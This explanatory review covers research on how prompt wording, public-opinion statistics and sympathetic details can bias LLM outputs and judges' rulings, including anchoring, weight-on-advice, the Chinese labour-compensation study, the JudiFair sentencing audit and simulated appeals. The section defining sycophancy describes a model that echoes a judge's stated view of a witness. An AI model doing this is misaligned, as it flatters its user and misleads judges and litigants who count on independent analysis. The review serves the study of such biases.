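# How AI output and prompt wording can bias judges' decisions

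## How wording can pass from a prompt into a judgment

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text to reply to written requests. Judges in many countries now use LLMs to search case law, summarise files and draft rulings. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers: standing instructions, case documents and the question itself. Prompts consist mostly of ordinary language, which is rarely neutral. A judge can ask whether a driver "hit" or "mowed down" a pedestrian, and a case file can hold a furious newspaper column next to the witness statements. Some of this language conveys extra-legal factors, such as public anger or sympathy for a party, which by law should not affect the outcome.

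Loaded wording in a prompt could affect the model's answer and, through it, a judge's decision. A related question is whether judges defer to the model at all or mostly adopt answers they already agree with. No known study follows a loaded prompt through to a real judgment. Each piece of evidence, whether about models or people, covers only part of that process.

### The three steps

Someone words a prompt, the model answers, and the judge uses the answer. A bias in the wording reaches the judgment only if it carries over into the model's answer and then into the judge's use of that answer.

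For wording to bias a judgment, the prompt must first contain something a neutral version would lack, such as a loaded adjective, a number with no basis, or a hint about the answer the user wants. This wording may come from the judge, from a clerk who typed the question, or from a software company whose standing instructions the judge never sees.

Next, the model's answer has to change because of that wording, which doesn't always happen. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested the model gpt-oss-120B on questions that came with a misleading number. On general-knowledge questions, the median pull of the number was zero because the model gave the answer it had learned. On questions about invented quantities, the median pull ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, where 1 means repeating the number as the answer. The human figure is about 0.49. The paper notes that copying may be sensible when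 the number is the only information available. A sentencing question differs from both kinds because there is no stored right answer for a new defendant, but the file contains much more than the number. Neither result therefore tells us much about how a number would affect a model's answer to a sentencing question.

An open instruction is also much easier to spot than loaded wording, such as a slanted summary of the facts. *Judge AI* (2026), which had GPT play an appellate judge, tried among other things telling it outright to take sympathy into account, an instruction that anyone reading the prompt would notice.

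Finally, the judge has to use the part of the answer that changed. Judges may skim past it, reject it or cut it when revising. They may also keep it in the reasons without it changing the outcome. That still matters, because the losing party and the appeal court read the reasons.

### Where the bias comes from

A judge can introduce bias by assuming a finding in the prompt, as in "explain why this claimant is not credible". *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) compared prompts designed to draw agreement from a Mistral model with neutral ones, and had other models grade the output for bias. Most of the graders found more biased text with the agreement-seeking prompts, though one small model found almost none with any prompt. The tasks concerned stereotypes, not legal disputes, so the study supports only the general claim that a prompt's wording can bias a model's output.

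Slanted wording can also come from the parties' documents. Pleadings are written to persuade, so a judge who uploads them for a summary puts both sides' advocacy into the prompt. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) puts models in this position with a template that supplies the facts, a summary of the legal issue and one argument from each side. Asking a neutral question does not protect the judge from the influence of these arguments. The judge usually reads the pleadings too, so a prosecutor's demand can reach the judge directly and then again in the model's summary, where it may look like the view of a neutral party. To attribute the result to the model, a researcher would need to know how the demand affected the judge on its own.

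A model can also lean one way because of its training, even when nobody has slanted the prompt. For example, Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five models an employment discrimination case and varied only the prestige of the company. Average awards against the prestigious company were roughly one and a half to three times as high. The models also rated a student as more moral when a classmate had broken her iPad than when the classmate had returned it intact. Liu ran each prompt only ten times per model, and the awards varied widely, with one model's ranging from $20 million to $325 million. Some of the gap may also not be bias, since a model might reasonably suppose that employees of a prestigious firm had lost higher pay.

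The three sources of slant need different remedies. Careful phrasing by the judge addresses the judge's own slant, but not slant from the pleadings or the model's training. A single striking answer from a chatbot cannot show that a particular phrase caused it, because answers also vary at random. To test the phrase, a researcher can change only that phrase and repeat the request often enough to average out the random variation. Any shift in the answers must then come from the phrase.

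### Five effects and where they act

Framing means wording the same facts or question differently so that one answer seems more natural. For example, a clerk might ask the model whether a tenant "refused to pay" when the file shows only that the rent did not arrive. Judges are susceptible to framing even without AI. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments, reports that judges evaluate a choice differently when it is presented as a gain rather than a loss.

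Anchoring occurs when a number or proposal that someone sees first pulls their later judgment toward it, even though it carries no information. For example, a model's draft might propose damages of €80,000, a figure taken from an unrelated case. The judge knows this but still awards more than she would have without the draft.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view its user has expressed. For example, if a judge mentions that a witness seemed evasive and asks for the model's assessment, the model may explain at length why the witness was evasive.

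Automation bias is following a machine's advice despite other information showing that the advice is wrong. For example, a judge might cite a precedent supplied by a model even though the clerk has noted that the court database has no such case. Researchers usually measure this bias by counting how often people abandon a right answer for wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of about 7% among 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in image patches, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside them. The method requires a known right answer, so it works for tissue samples but mostly not for prison sentences.

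Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits what one already believes. For example, a judge who believes two bail applicants are dangerous might quote the model's warning about one but dismiss its reassurance about the other as the output of a mere tool.

Framing and anchoring can affect the model, the judge, or both in turn. Sycophancy occurs in the model, while automation bias and selective adherence occur in the judge. Automation bias leads a judge to accept bad advice that contradicts the evidence in front of them, whereas selective adherence leads a judge to reject good advice that is unwelcome. When a finished judgment agrees with the model, the judge may have deferred to the model, accepted its advice because it was welcome, or read the same file and, like the model, got it right. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the judge thought before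 seeing the advice.

### Weight on advice

Psychologists have a standard way of doing this. A person gives a numerical estimate, sees someone else's estimate and then may revise. (This literature calls the person who decides "the judge", whoever it is, which causes some confusion when one searches it for courts.) Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the usual measure:

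weight on advice = (final view − first view) / (advice − first view)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. Suppose a judge is inclined to impose a 24-month sentence, sees a model's suggestion of 36 months and settles on 28. The judge has moved 4 months out of a possible 12, so the weight is 4/12, or one third.

Now suppose the model would have suggested 30 months in reply to a neutral prompt, and loaded wording raised that to 36. With the same weight of one third, the neutral advice would have moved the judge from 24 to 26. The wording has therefore added two months to the sentence. In general, as long as the first view and the weight stay the same:

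change in the sentence = weight on advice × change in the advice

Here the judgment changes by 1/3 × 6 = 2 months. If either factor is zero, the wording has no effect on the judgment. Experiments on models estimate the change in the advice, and experiments on people estimate the weight they give it. Multiplying the two estimates gives a rough guess at the effect, but this assumes a judge would give advice of 36 months the same weight as advice of 30. A judge might well find 36 absurd and ignore it.

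Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants to measure how much weight people give advice. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the adviser sounded good. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found an average weight of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. The expert's weight was 0.55 under a different calculation that lets large disagreements count for more. A weight of one third is therefore plausible for the invented judge, but it comes from people who were estimating prices and quantities rather than sentencing anyone.

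The average weight given to advice can also differ from the weight any individual judge gives it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and found that compromise is the most common response overall, but people also often reject advice entirely and sometimes adopt it in full. For example, three judges might all start at 24 months and see advice of 36. If two stay at 24 and one moves to 36, the average weight is one third and the average sentence is 28 months, the same as if all three had moved to 28. The whole increase, however, falls on one defendant, who gets an extra year.

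The formula is undefined when the judge decides first and asks the model only for reasons, as judges do in the Shenzhen courts' system. If a judge settles on 24 months and tells the model to justify it, the judge's first and final views are both 24. The "advice" is also 24, because the model has only supplied arguments for the judge's own number. The calculation is then (24 − 24) / (24 − 24), or zero divided by zero, which has no value. Rosbach and colleagues note that the measure has this defect whenever the advice equals the first estimate.

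The model's draft may have affected the sentence even though the value for its weight is missing. Suppose this judge, writing the reasons alone, would have found the case for 24 months weaker than expected and reduced the sentence to 20. The model's fluent draft would then have added four months by preventing that doubt, and comparing "before" with "after" could not detect the effect. Detecting it would require having some judges write their own reasons, giving others the model's, and comparing the two groups' final sentences.

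Sycophancy is a subtler problem. Bailey and colleagues explain that moving halfway towards an adviser's view is usually good policy if the adviser is well-intentioned and has reached an independent estimate. A model that has picked up the judge's leaning from the prompt is not independent, so a judge who becomes more confident because it agrees is counting their own opinion twice.

### Judges and worthless numbers, before AI

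Anchoring is the best-studied of these effects in courts, and research on it began long before chatbots. This research applies to the last step of the path, when a person makes a decision after reading something.

The most famous experiments are in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by the German psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack. The paper reports three studies, all with legal professionals, though people often retell it, not quite accurately, as a story about judges who rolled dice. In one study, a journalist asked whether the sentence in a rape case would be higher or lower than either one year or three years. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the set-up of the other two. Practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of 13 years' experience, read the file of a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's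 demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number was random. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence. Those who saw nine months gave higher sentences.

Participants might not have believed the statement, so this time junior lawyers rolled dice themselves and wrote the result into the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. The dice were loaded to give either three or nine. Although 79% of these lawyers said the number was irrelevant to their decision, those who rolled nine gave harsher sentences than those who rolled three.

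The samples were small, with 42 participants in the journalist study, 39 in the random-number study and 52 in the dice study. The effects were large: 0.83, 0.71 and 0.80 in terms of d, which is the gap between the two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. (By convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 large.)

In an earlier experiment reported in *Anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack), judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months, although a computer science student had made both demands. The gap between the sentences was a bit over a third of the 22-month gap between the demands. This ratio is similar to weight on advice, but because it compares two groups, it doesn't require recording each judge's first view.

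Small studies with large effects deserve some suspicion, and a meta-analysis is a good way to check them. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants, of whom 2,177 were legal professionals (a group that included 244 law students).

| Comparison | Pooled effect (d) | After correction for unpublished null results | Laypeople | Professionals |
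|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor against no anchor | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| High anchor against low anchor | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The correction reduces the effect by about a third, but the effect is still large. Professionals anchored slightly less than laypeople in both kinds of study, but the differences were not statistically significant, so legal training seems to be a weak defence at best. Compared with no anchor, irrelevant numbers had nearly as large an effect as relevant ones (0.52 against 0.59).

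These findings may not fully carry over to a number in a model's draft, because participants in the dice studies had to compare the number with the right sentence before deciding. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger meta-analysis that goes well beyond law, finds a large effect overall but a weak or absent one for numbers that people merely happen to see. A figure mentioned in passing in a model's case summary may therefore have little effect. A proposed sentence at the end of a draft could have more, because the judge has to accept or change it, which is close to what the experiments asked people to do.

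The evidence is mixed on whether the source of a number matters. In the sentencing experiments it hardly seemed to, since numbers from students, journalists and dice all influenced the lawyers' sentences. In the advice experiments, the adviser's apparent quality mattered more than any other factor tested. Timing may explain the difference. The lawyers encountered the number before they had settled on a sentence, whereas people in advice experiments have already written down their own estimate. If that is right, a judge who notes a provisional sentence before opening the model's draft should be less influenced by it than one who starts from the draft, though none of these experiments tested this.

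A prompt can carry more than numbers. Engel's survey cites experiments in which emotions affected how judges evaluated a case, and others in which judges had trouble ignoring evidence they knew to be inadmissible. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) lists framing and confirmation bias, along with anchoring, among the effects that experiments have found in judges and jurors. A judge who reads a slanted text can therefore absorb the slant, whether a person or a model wrote it. Whether models produce such text when a prompt invites it has to be tested on the models themselves.

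## Public anger added to prompts in Chinese labour cases

In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, Xie, He and colleagues tested whether public anger can shift a model's answer in Chinese labour disputes. They had five models predict how much compensation employers would have to pay in 10,000 real cases, first from the case alone and then with statistics about hostile social media comments added to the prompt. With the statistics, average predictions rose for all five models, by between 6% and 109%. The experiment did not test what judges would do with the models' answers.

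### How the test worked

The comments came from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Xie and colleagues collected 319,448 comments on labour issues from 386 videos and kept 309,642 after removing those that contained only punctuation, emojis or usernames. They trained a small classifier that separated negative comments from the rest with 92% accuracy, and then sorted the relevant comments into five topics. Of the about 147,000 comments in these topics, 78% were negative. The negative share was highest for legal relations between workers and employers (86%) and lowest for evaluations of employers (74%).

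The cases, dated from 2019 to 2021, came from China Judgments Online, the courts' public database. All concerned a provision on employers who fail to pay wages in full. The researchers removed the judges' reasoning and rulings, along with names, regions and genders. To calculate each court's award, they used the model ChatGLM-4 to extract every payment from the ruling and a script to add them up. They give no error rate for this extraction, although every later result depends on it.

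The first prompt told the model to act as a judge and decide strictly according to labour law. The second gave it five topics of public opinion, each with the number of comments, the share that were negative, the level of engagement and the average number of replies. The models received only these figures, for example that 80% of comments about workers' income were negative, and not the comments themselves. The experiment therefore tests the effect of an extra-legal factor, public anger, rather than the effect of emotional wording.

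### How far the predictions moved

Xie and colleagues measure how far a prediction is from the court's award, as a share of that award:

deviation = (predicted compensation − court's award) / court's award

A deviation of 0.5 means that the model predicted 50% more than the court awarded. The formula is undefined when the court awarded nothing, which happens whenever the worker loses. The paper recommends considering another method for such cases but does not specify one.

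| Model | Average deviation before | Average deviation after | Rise in the average prediction, relative to the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| farui-plus | 0.851 | 2.874 | 109% |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.818 | 1.649 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.518 | 0.784 | 18% |
| ChatGLM-4-9b | 1.263 | 1.460 | 9% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 0.396 | 0.476 | 6% |

The last column follows from the other two. If the court awarded 10,000 yuan, the averages for farui-plus, Alibaba's legal model, correspond to a prediction of 18,510 yuan before the statistics were added to the prompt and 38,740 yuan after. For DeepSeek V2.5, the prediction rises from 13,960 to 14,760 yuan. If a judge gave the model's figure a weight of one third, the statistics would raise the award by about 270 yuan with DeepSeek and about 6,700 yuan with farui-plus, unless the judge dismissed farui-plus's figure as too high.

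Even without public opinion statistics in the prompt, the predictions were poor. ChatGLM-4-9b's predictions were on average 126% higher than the courts' figures, and adding public opinion raised that by only another 20 percentage points. For ChatGLM, Qwen and DeepSeek, the original error was larger than the shift caused by public opinion.

The averages also hide large differences between occupational groups. Each model's overall figure is the unweighted average of nine groups, and most of the rise for farui-plus comes from one of them, elementary occupations such as cleaning and labouring. In that group its deviation went from 0.37 to 15.68, which means predicting almost 17 times what the courts awarded. Without that group, its average deviation would have risen from 0.91 to 1.27. For service and sales workers, its deviation fell from 4.16 to 0.66. A few extreme predictions could produce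 swings like these, particularly where the award was small, but the paper does not report medians, which would help show whether this happened.

The direction of the shift is more convincing than its size. Across the 45 combinations of five models and nine occupational groups, the average deviation rose in 42, fell in two and stayed the same in one, so something about the second prompt clearly pushed predictions up.

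### The amplification ratio and the inflation multiple

Xie and colleagues rely heavily on two further measures, and neither works well. The first, which they call the opinion-influenced compensation deviation ratio, divides the later error by the size of the baseline error:

amplification ratio = (later prediction − court's award) / |baseline prediction − court's award|

A ratio above 1 is taken as a sign that public opinion increased the models' discrepancy with the courts. The average ratios range from 62 for DeepSeek to 560 for farui-plus.

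The ratio becomes huge whenever the baseline prediction was nearly right, so it penalises models that were accurate to begin with. Suppose the court awarded 10,000 yuan, and a model predicted 10,010 at first and 12,000 with the statistics. The ratio is 2,000/10, or 200, although the prediction rose by only about 20%. If a worse model predicted 15,000 at first and 30,000 with the statistics, its prediction would double, but its ratio would be only 20,000/5,000, or 4.

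Averaging makes this worse. If the ratio is 1 in 999 cases and the error grows from 1 yuan to 100,000 yuan in one more case, the average ratio is about 101.

The published figures have this problem. For farui-plus, the ratio is 39 in elementary occupations, where its predictions became very inaccurate, but 2,488 for managers, where its deviation rose from 0.44 to 1.29. Its ratio for service and sales workers is 582, even though its average prediction there moved closer to the courts' decisions. Xie and colleagues also cite DeepSeek's ratio of 253 in elementary occupations as evidence of vulnerability, but DeepSeek's average deviation in that group fell from 0.72 to 0.43.

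The second measure, the compensation inflation multiple, is the later prediction divided by the court's award, which equals the later deviation plus one. For farui-plus, the deviation is 2.874 and the multiple is 3.873, and the other models' figures also match apart from rounding. The multiple therefore adds no evidence to the table above. It also leaves out the baseline prediction, so it cannot show how much public opinion changed the prediction. ChatGLM-4-9b has a multiple of 2.46, but its baseline prediction, made without the statistics, would already give 2.26.

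A simpler measure would be the percentage change in each prediction between the two prompts, reported as both a median and a mean. The court's award is useful for judging accuracy but isn't needed to tell whether the prompt had an effect.

### What else could have raised the predictions

Public anger is only one possible cause of the increase. According to Xie and colleagues, the public opinion figures "replaced the original judicial context" in the prompt. If this context included the instruction to decide strictly by labour law, the second prompt removed that instruction as well as adding public opinion, and the removal alone might have raised the predictions.

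The paper also reports no control with neutral figures. A good control would have changed only the share of negative comments in the second prompt, from 80% to 20%, or used statistics about an unrelated subject instead. If predictions had still gone up, the cause would have been the extra numbers or the longer prompt, not the anger.

The breakdown by topic offers a rough substitute. If anger drives the predictions, the topic with the largest share of negative comments should produce higher predictions. The inflation multiple was higher for legal relations (86% negative) than for evaluations of employers (74%) in only two of the five models, Gemma and Qwen. For farui-plus, legal relations had the lowest multiple of any topic. This is weak evidence because the gap between 74% and 86% is narrow, but it doesn't support the idea that more anger leads to higher predicted amounts.

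The claim that the models are especially unstable in cases about low-skilled workers has a similar problem, because it depends largely on the amplification ratio and on farui-plus. In the other four models, the average deviation rose by only 0.18 for elementary occupations, compared with 0.76 for professionals and 0.72 for technicians, mostly because of Gemma.

A simulation of Chinese civil trials suggests why tests of public anger need controls. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model Kimi-K2.5 played the judge in 30 cases and then graded its judgments against the real ones. Adding public-opinion pressure to the judge's role lowered the average score from 5.47 to 5.14, but asking for a formalist judge lowered it to 4.84, and pressure to close cases efficiently lowered it to 4.89. Of the six changes tested in the judge's role, public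 opinion lowered the score the least. The score measures only closeness to the real judgment, so it doesn't show whether public opinion made the awards larger or smaller.

The models that Xie and colleagues tested are also small or dated. Three of them have only 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and DeepSeek V2.5 came out in 2024. More recent models may be less easily swayed. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) found that emotional statements by defendants left 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged when 20 newer models played jurors.

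No judge took part in the study. Xie and colleagues suggest that judges affected by public anger "might unconsciously phrase prompts with emotional or value-laden terms", or might favour outputs that agree with their own view. They cite Liu and Li's study of how judges in the Shenzhen courts use a model. The suggestion is reasonable, but it remains a hypothesis, because the researchers put the statistics into the prompts themselves and did not observe how judges word prompts or which answers they prefer.

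### The JudiFair audit

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, ran a better-controlled experiment on Chinese criminal cases. They started with 1,100 real judgments and 65 labels, which are facts that should not affect a sentence, such as the defendant's wealth, the judge's religion or whether the court broadcast the trial online. Each label has two or more possible values, 161 in total. They wrote each value separately into every case to create JudiFair, a dataset of 177,100 case descriptions.

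Two versions of a case might differ only in whether the defendant has no savings or a million yuan. The researchers left out crimes for which the law makes the changed fact relevant, as it does a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They told 16 models to act as a judge and give a sentence in months, without reasons. The main analysis covers 15 of these models, run with the randomness setting at zero.

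To estimate the effect of each fact, they fitted this equation:

ln(sentence + 1) = effect of the fact + a constant for each case + error

The constant accounts for everything that stays the same between versions of a case, so the estimate compares each case only with itself. The logarithm turns the effect into a percentage. For example, the estimate for a penniless defendant in the model Mistral NeMo is −0.128. Since e^(−0.128) is about 0.88, the sentence falls by around 12%, so a 60-month sentence would become about 53 months.

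Converted in this way, some of the effects that reached statistical significance are as follows.

| Fact in the case | Compared with | Change in sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant has no savings | A million yuan in savings | 5–12% shorter in at least seven models, 8% longer in LFM 7B |
| Defendant was under compulsory measures (such as detention) before trial | No such measures | 2–10% longer in at least seven models, 4% shorter in DeepSeek R1-32B |
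| A high court hears the case | A primary court | 2–10% longer in at least ten models |
| The court broadcast the trial online | No broadcast | 2–9% longer in at least five models |
| Defendant is a woman | A man | 4–11% longer in six models, 3% shorter in GLM-4 and Phi 4 |
| Defendant is from an ethnic minority | Han Chinese | 6–13% shorter in six models, 2–4% longer in GLM-4 and LFM 7B |

Of these factors, the online broadcast is the closest to public pressure. Its effect was largest in Llama 3.1 8B, where it would add five to six months to a 60-month sentence. The model may have learned that trials with an audience are usually serious. Hu and colleagues raise the same possibility for the level of the court, since higher courts generally handle more serious crimes. Such a pattern would help a model predict sentences in real cases, but it doesn't justify punishing one defendant more than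 another for the same act.

Some of the effects make no sense. Gemini Flash 1.5 gave sentences about 12% longer when the prompt described the judge as having no savings rather than a million yuan, while LFM 7B gave sentences 40% shorter. Hu and colleagues write that models generally treat female defendants more leniently where gender matters, as human courts do, but in their detailed results, more models gave women longer sentences than gave them shorter ones.

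At the threshold that Hu and colleagues used, about ten of 96 comparisons would look significant by chance alone. They therefore tested whether each model had more significant effects than chance would produce, and 14 of the 15 did. The exception was LFM 40B, but this is weak evidence that it is fair, because its sentence changed in 59% of cases when a label changed, compared with about 17% for the median model. Models with more erratic sentences tended to have fewer significant effects, probably because the noise hid them.

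The models' sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, much more than any one fact changed them. Models with smaller errors tended to show more bias, perhaps because learning to predict real sentences also means learning the prejudices in them. Newer models were no fairer than older ones, but all 16 came out between January 2024 and January 2025, and most were small or mid-sized models that do not reason step by step before answering.

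JudiFair changes only one fact at a time, so it is easier than in the labour study to attribute a shift to a particular part of the prompt. The shifts are also mostly smaller. Qwen2.5-7B, which was tested in both studies, predicted 18% more compensation on average when the prompt included the public opinion figures, while no single fact in JudiFair changed its prison sentences by more than about 11%. Prison terms and unpaid wages are too different for a strict comparison, but the gap is what one would expect if several changes in the labour prompt had acted together.

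JudiFair is also somewhat artificial, because real case files do not mention the presiding judge's savings. A model might reasonably infer that such a sentence was put in its prompt for a purpose. The sentences are also unemotional. "Defendant has no savings" is a reason for sympathy but not an appeal for it, whereas a defence lawyer would describe the defendant's hungry children.

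## A sympathetic defendant in simulated appeals

Details like the hungry children may well sway real judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had 31 US federal judges decide the same war-crimes appeal, but gave some of them a more sympathetic defendant. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran later gave the case to GPT-4o for *Judge AI*, which lets us compare judges and a model on the same extra-legal factor. In both experiments the slant was in the case file and no judge saw a model's answer, so the results don't show how a model's output affects judges.

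### The war-crimes appeal

The case was a lightly altered version of a real one. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had convicted Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army, of aiding crimes by Serb forces in Bosnia. The appeals chamber acquitted him because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his support towards those crimes. The judges in the experiment had about an hour to read the facts, the briefs, the trial judgment, the statute and one earlier appeal decision. They then affirmed or reversed the conviction.

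Spamann and Klöhn made four versions of the case by independently varying the precedent (an earlier decision) and the defendant. Some judges received a precedent ruling that specific direction is not required, which supports affirming the conviction, and the others received one ruling that it is required, which supports reversing it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and helped to lead a reconciliation commission after the war, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

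The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, while the affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared the judges with 91 students from elite US law schools and found that the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

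The percentages below follow from the differences between groups that *Judge AI* reports.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges who affirmed | Students who affirmed | GPT-4o runs that affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Affirming | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Affirming | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

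With both precedents combined, the judges affirmed 56% of the time for Horvat and 93% for Vuković. This gap of 37 percentage points is smaller than the published gap of 45 but still large.

This result rests on very few decisions, however. The percentages imply that only eight of the 31 judges reversed, seven of them for Horvat. Three of the eight gave reasons suggesting that they had meant to affirm. Correcting these three votes would shrink the gap to between 18 and 31 points, depending on which defendant's cases they were. The judges also reversed Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent supported affirming it, a pattern that no theory explains and that is probably due to chance. Posner and Saran add that remorse may have some legal relevance, since a judge could take it as a sign that the defendant had lacked criminal intent.

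Other research nevertheless makes a sympathy effect plausible. Rachlinski and Wistrich reviewed experiments and field studies and concluded that judges sometimes rule more favourably for sympathetic litigants. Precedent again had a barely detectable effect in *Judges in the Lab*, in which 299 judges from seven countries decided an international criminal appeal.

In their written reasons, the 31 judges discussed precedent, the statute and policy, and none mentioned the defendant's character. If sympathy did influence some of them, neither the losing party nor an appeal court could have learned that from the judgment.

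### GPT-4o as the appeals judge

Posner and Saran ran each version of the case 25 times. GPT-4o affirmed the conviction 98% of the time when the precedent supported affirming and 76% when it supported reversing, a statistically significant difference. It affirmed slightly more often for Horvat (90%) than for Vuković (84%), the reverse of the judges' pattern, but this difference was not significant. GPT-4o therefore resembled the students more than the judges. It did not always follow precedent, however, since it still upheld most convictions when the precedent supported reversing, and Posner and Saran suspect a general leaning towards affirming. All 100 runs came from one model, so they measure how stable its answers are, not how much a population of decision-makers would vary.

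They then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they asked it to predict the votes of 25 federal judges, its answer was 17 or 18 votes to affirm in every version. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should consider sympathy too, it mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work but dismissed it as no defense to his crimes. How sympathetic the defendant was still made no significant difference, and now the precedent didn't either.

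Another attempt used "The Case of the Speluncean Explorers", a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In it, five fictional judges with different philosophies disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of Fuller's judges would reverse Horvat's conviction. But when Posner and Saran told it to adopt each judge's philosophy, it affirmed every time. When playing a legal realist, who believes that judges weigh consequences and morality as well as rules, it gave policy reasons for the result that the precedent already supported.

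Only one prompt produced a sympathy effect. Asked to assess the trial court's work as a legal scholar, GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was Horvat. Posner and Saran see this as a step towards human judging, but the judges had leaned the other way. One significant result among several attempts could also be luck. The failure of the other prompts is mildly reassuring about open requests for sympathy. It is weaker evidence about subtle wording, because an explicit request may be what leads a model to respond that sympathy is irrelevant.

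Results from newer models were more mixed. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for GPT-4o, so it had been given summaries, but four newer models could read both documents in full. Posner and Saran tested each of the four at two randomness settings. Like the judges, Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant in both of its tests, and GPT-4.1 did so in one. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic defendant in one test, and the other four tests showed no effect.

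Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries removed the subtle cues about the defendant. This doesn't fit their set-up very well, because the cues were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. GPT-4o also referred to Horvat's reconciliation work when they asked it to consider sympathy. A simpler explanation is that models differ. Gemini 3 Pro read everything and ignored sympathy. Its average distance from the judges across the four versions, about 0.6, is roughly what a model would get by following the precedent every time.

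### A car accident with a clearer answer

Because few judges hear war-crimes appeals, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) moved to an ordinary car accident, using an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges for *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). A passenger is severely injured while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

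Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. A Wyoming court must follow a clear rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court must follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both people lived at the time. They also varied which of the two people was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

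By this measure, the judges reached the legally correct outcome 52% of the time. GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs.

The gap arises partly from how the experiment defines a correct answer. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard allows only one outcome, since it lists several relevant connections, including the place of the injury. The judges followed Wyoming's clear rule in 10 of 13 cases (77%), but gave the "correct" answer under South Dakota's standard in only 22 of 48 (46%). Some of those 26 departures may have been legitimate uses of discretion, but others were plain mistakes, such as looking at where the parties lived at the time of the trial rather than the accident.

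Unlike in the war-crimes appeal, the judges did not favour the sympathetic party. They chose Kansas law, which helps the driver, in 10 of 30 cases when the driver was sympathetic and in 9 of 31 when the passenger was. Sympathy may matter less in a dispute between two private people, or the effect in the earlier experiment may have been partly luck.

The judges applied the damages cap in only 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. Every version of the file described her injuries in gruesome detail, so the experiment cannot show whether the judges were reacting to the injuries or disliked caps on principle.

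GPT-5 showed neither tendency. But it gave the legally correct answer every time, so the test could have missed a slight leaning towards one party. Such a leaning would have been easier to detect in less accurate models, yet none of the seven others that Posner and Saran tested favoured the sympathetic party either. Gemini 3 Pro also gave the legally correct answer 100% of the time, GPT-4o 90%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50%. A third of GPT-4o's wrong answers mentioned that Nebraska had no cap, while none of the judges who made the same error mentioned this. A model unaffected by sympathy might still follow the better argument, but neither accident study tested this by varying the quality of the briefs.

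### Hardship stories and fixed thresholds

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found similar indifference outside the law. They gave eight models nine decisions in healthcare, finance and education, each with explicit rules. In one, a bank requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the right answer is to refuse. One version of the prompt added a vivid story about the applicant's unsafe housing, and another added a neutral passage of about the same length on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden. A third version raised the score to 700 to check that the models would change their answer when the relevant facts changed, which they did 82% of the time across all the decisions.

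The emotional stories changed the approval rate by an average of −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. Chun and Elkins express this as Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two proportions:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

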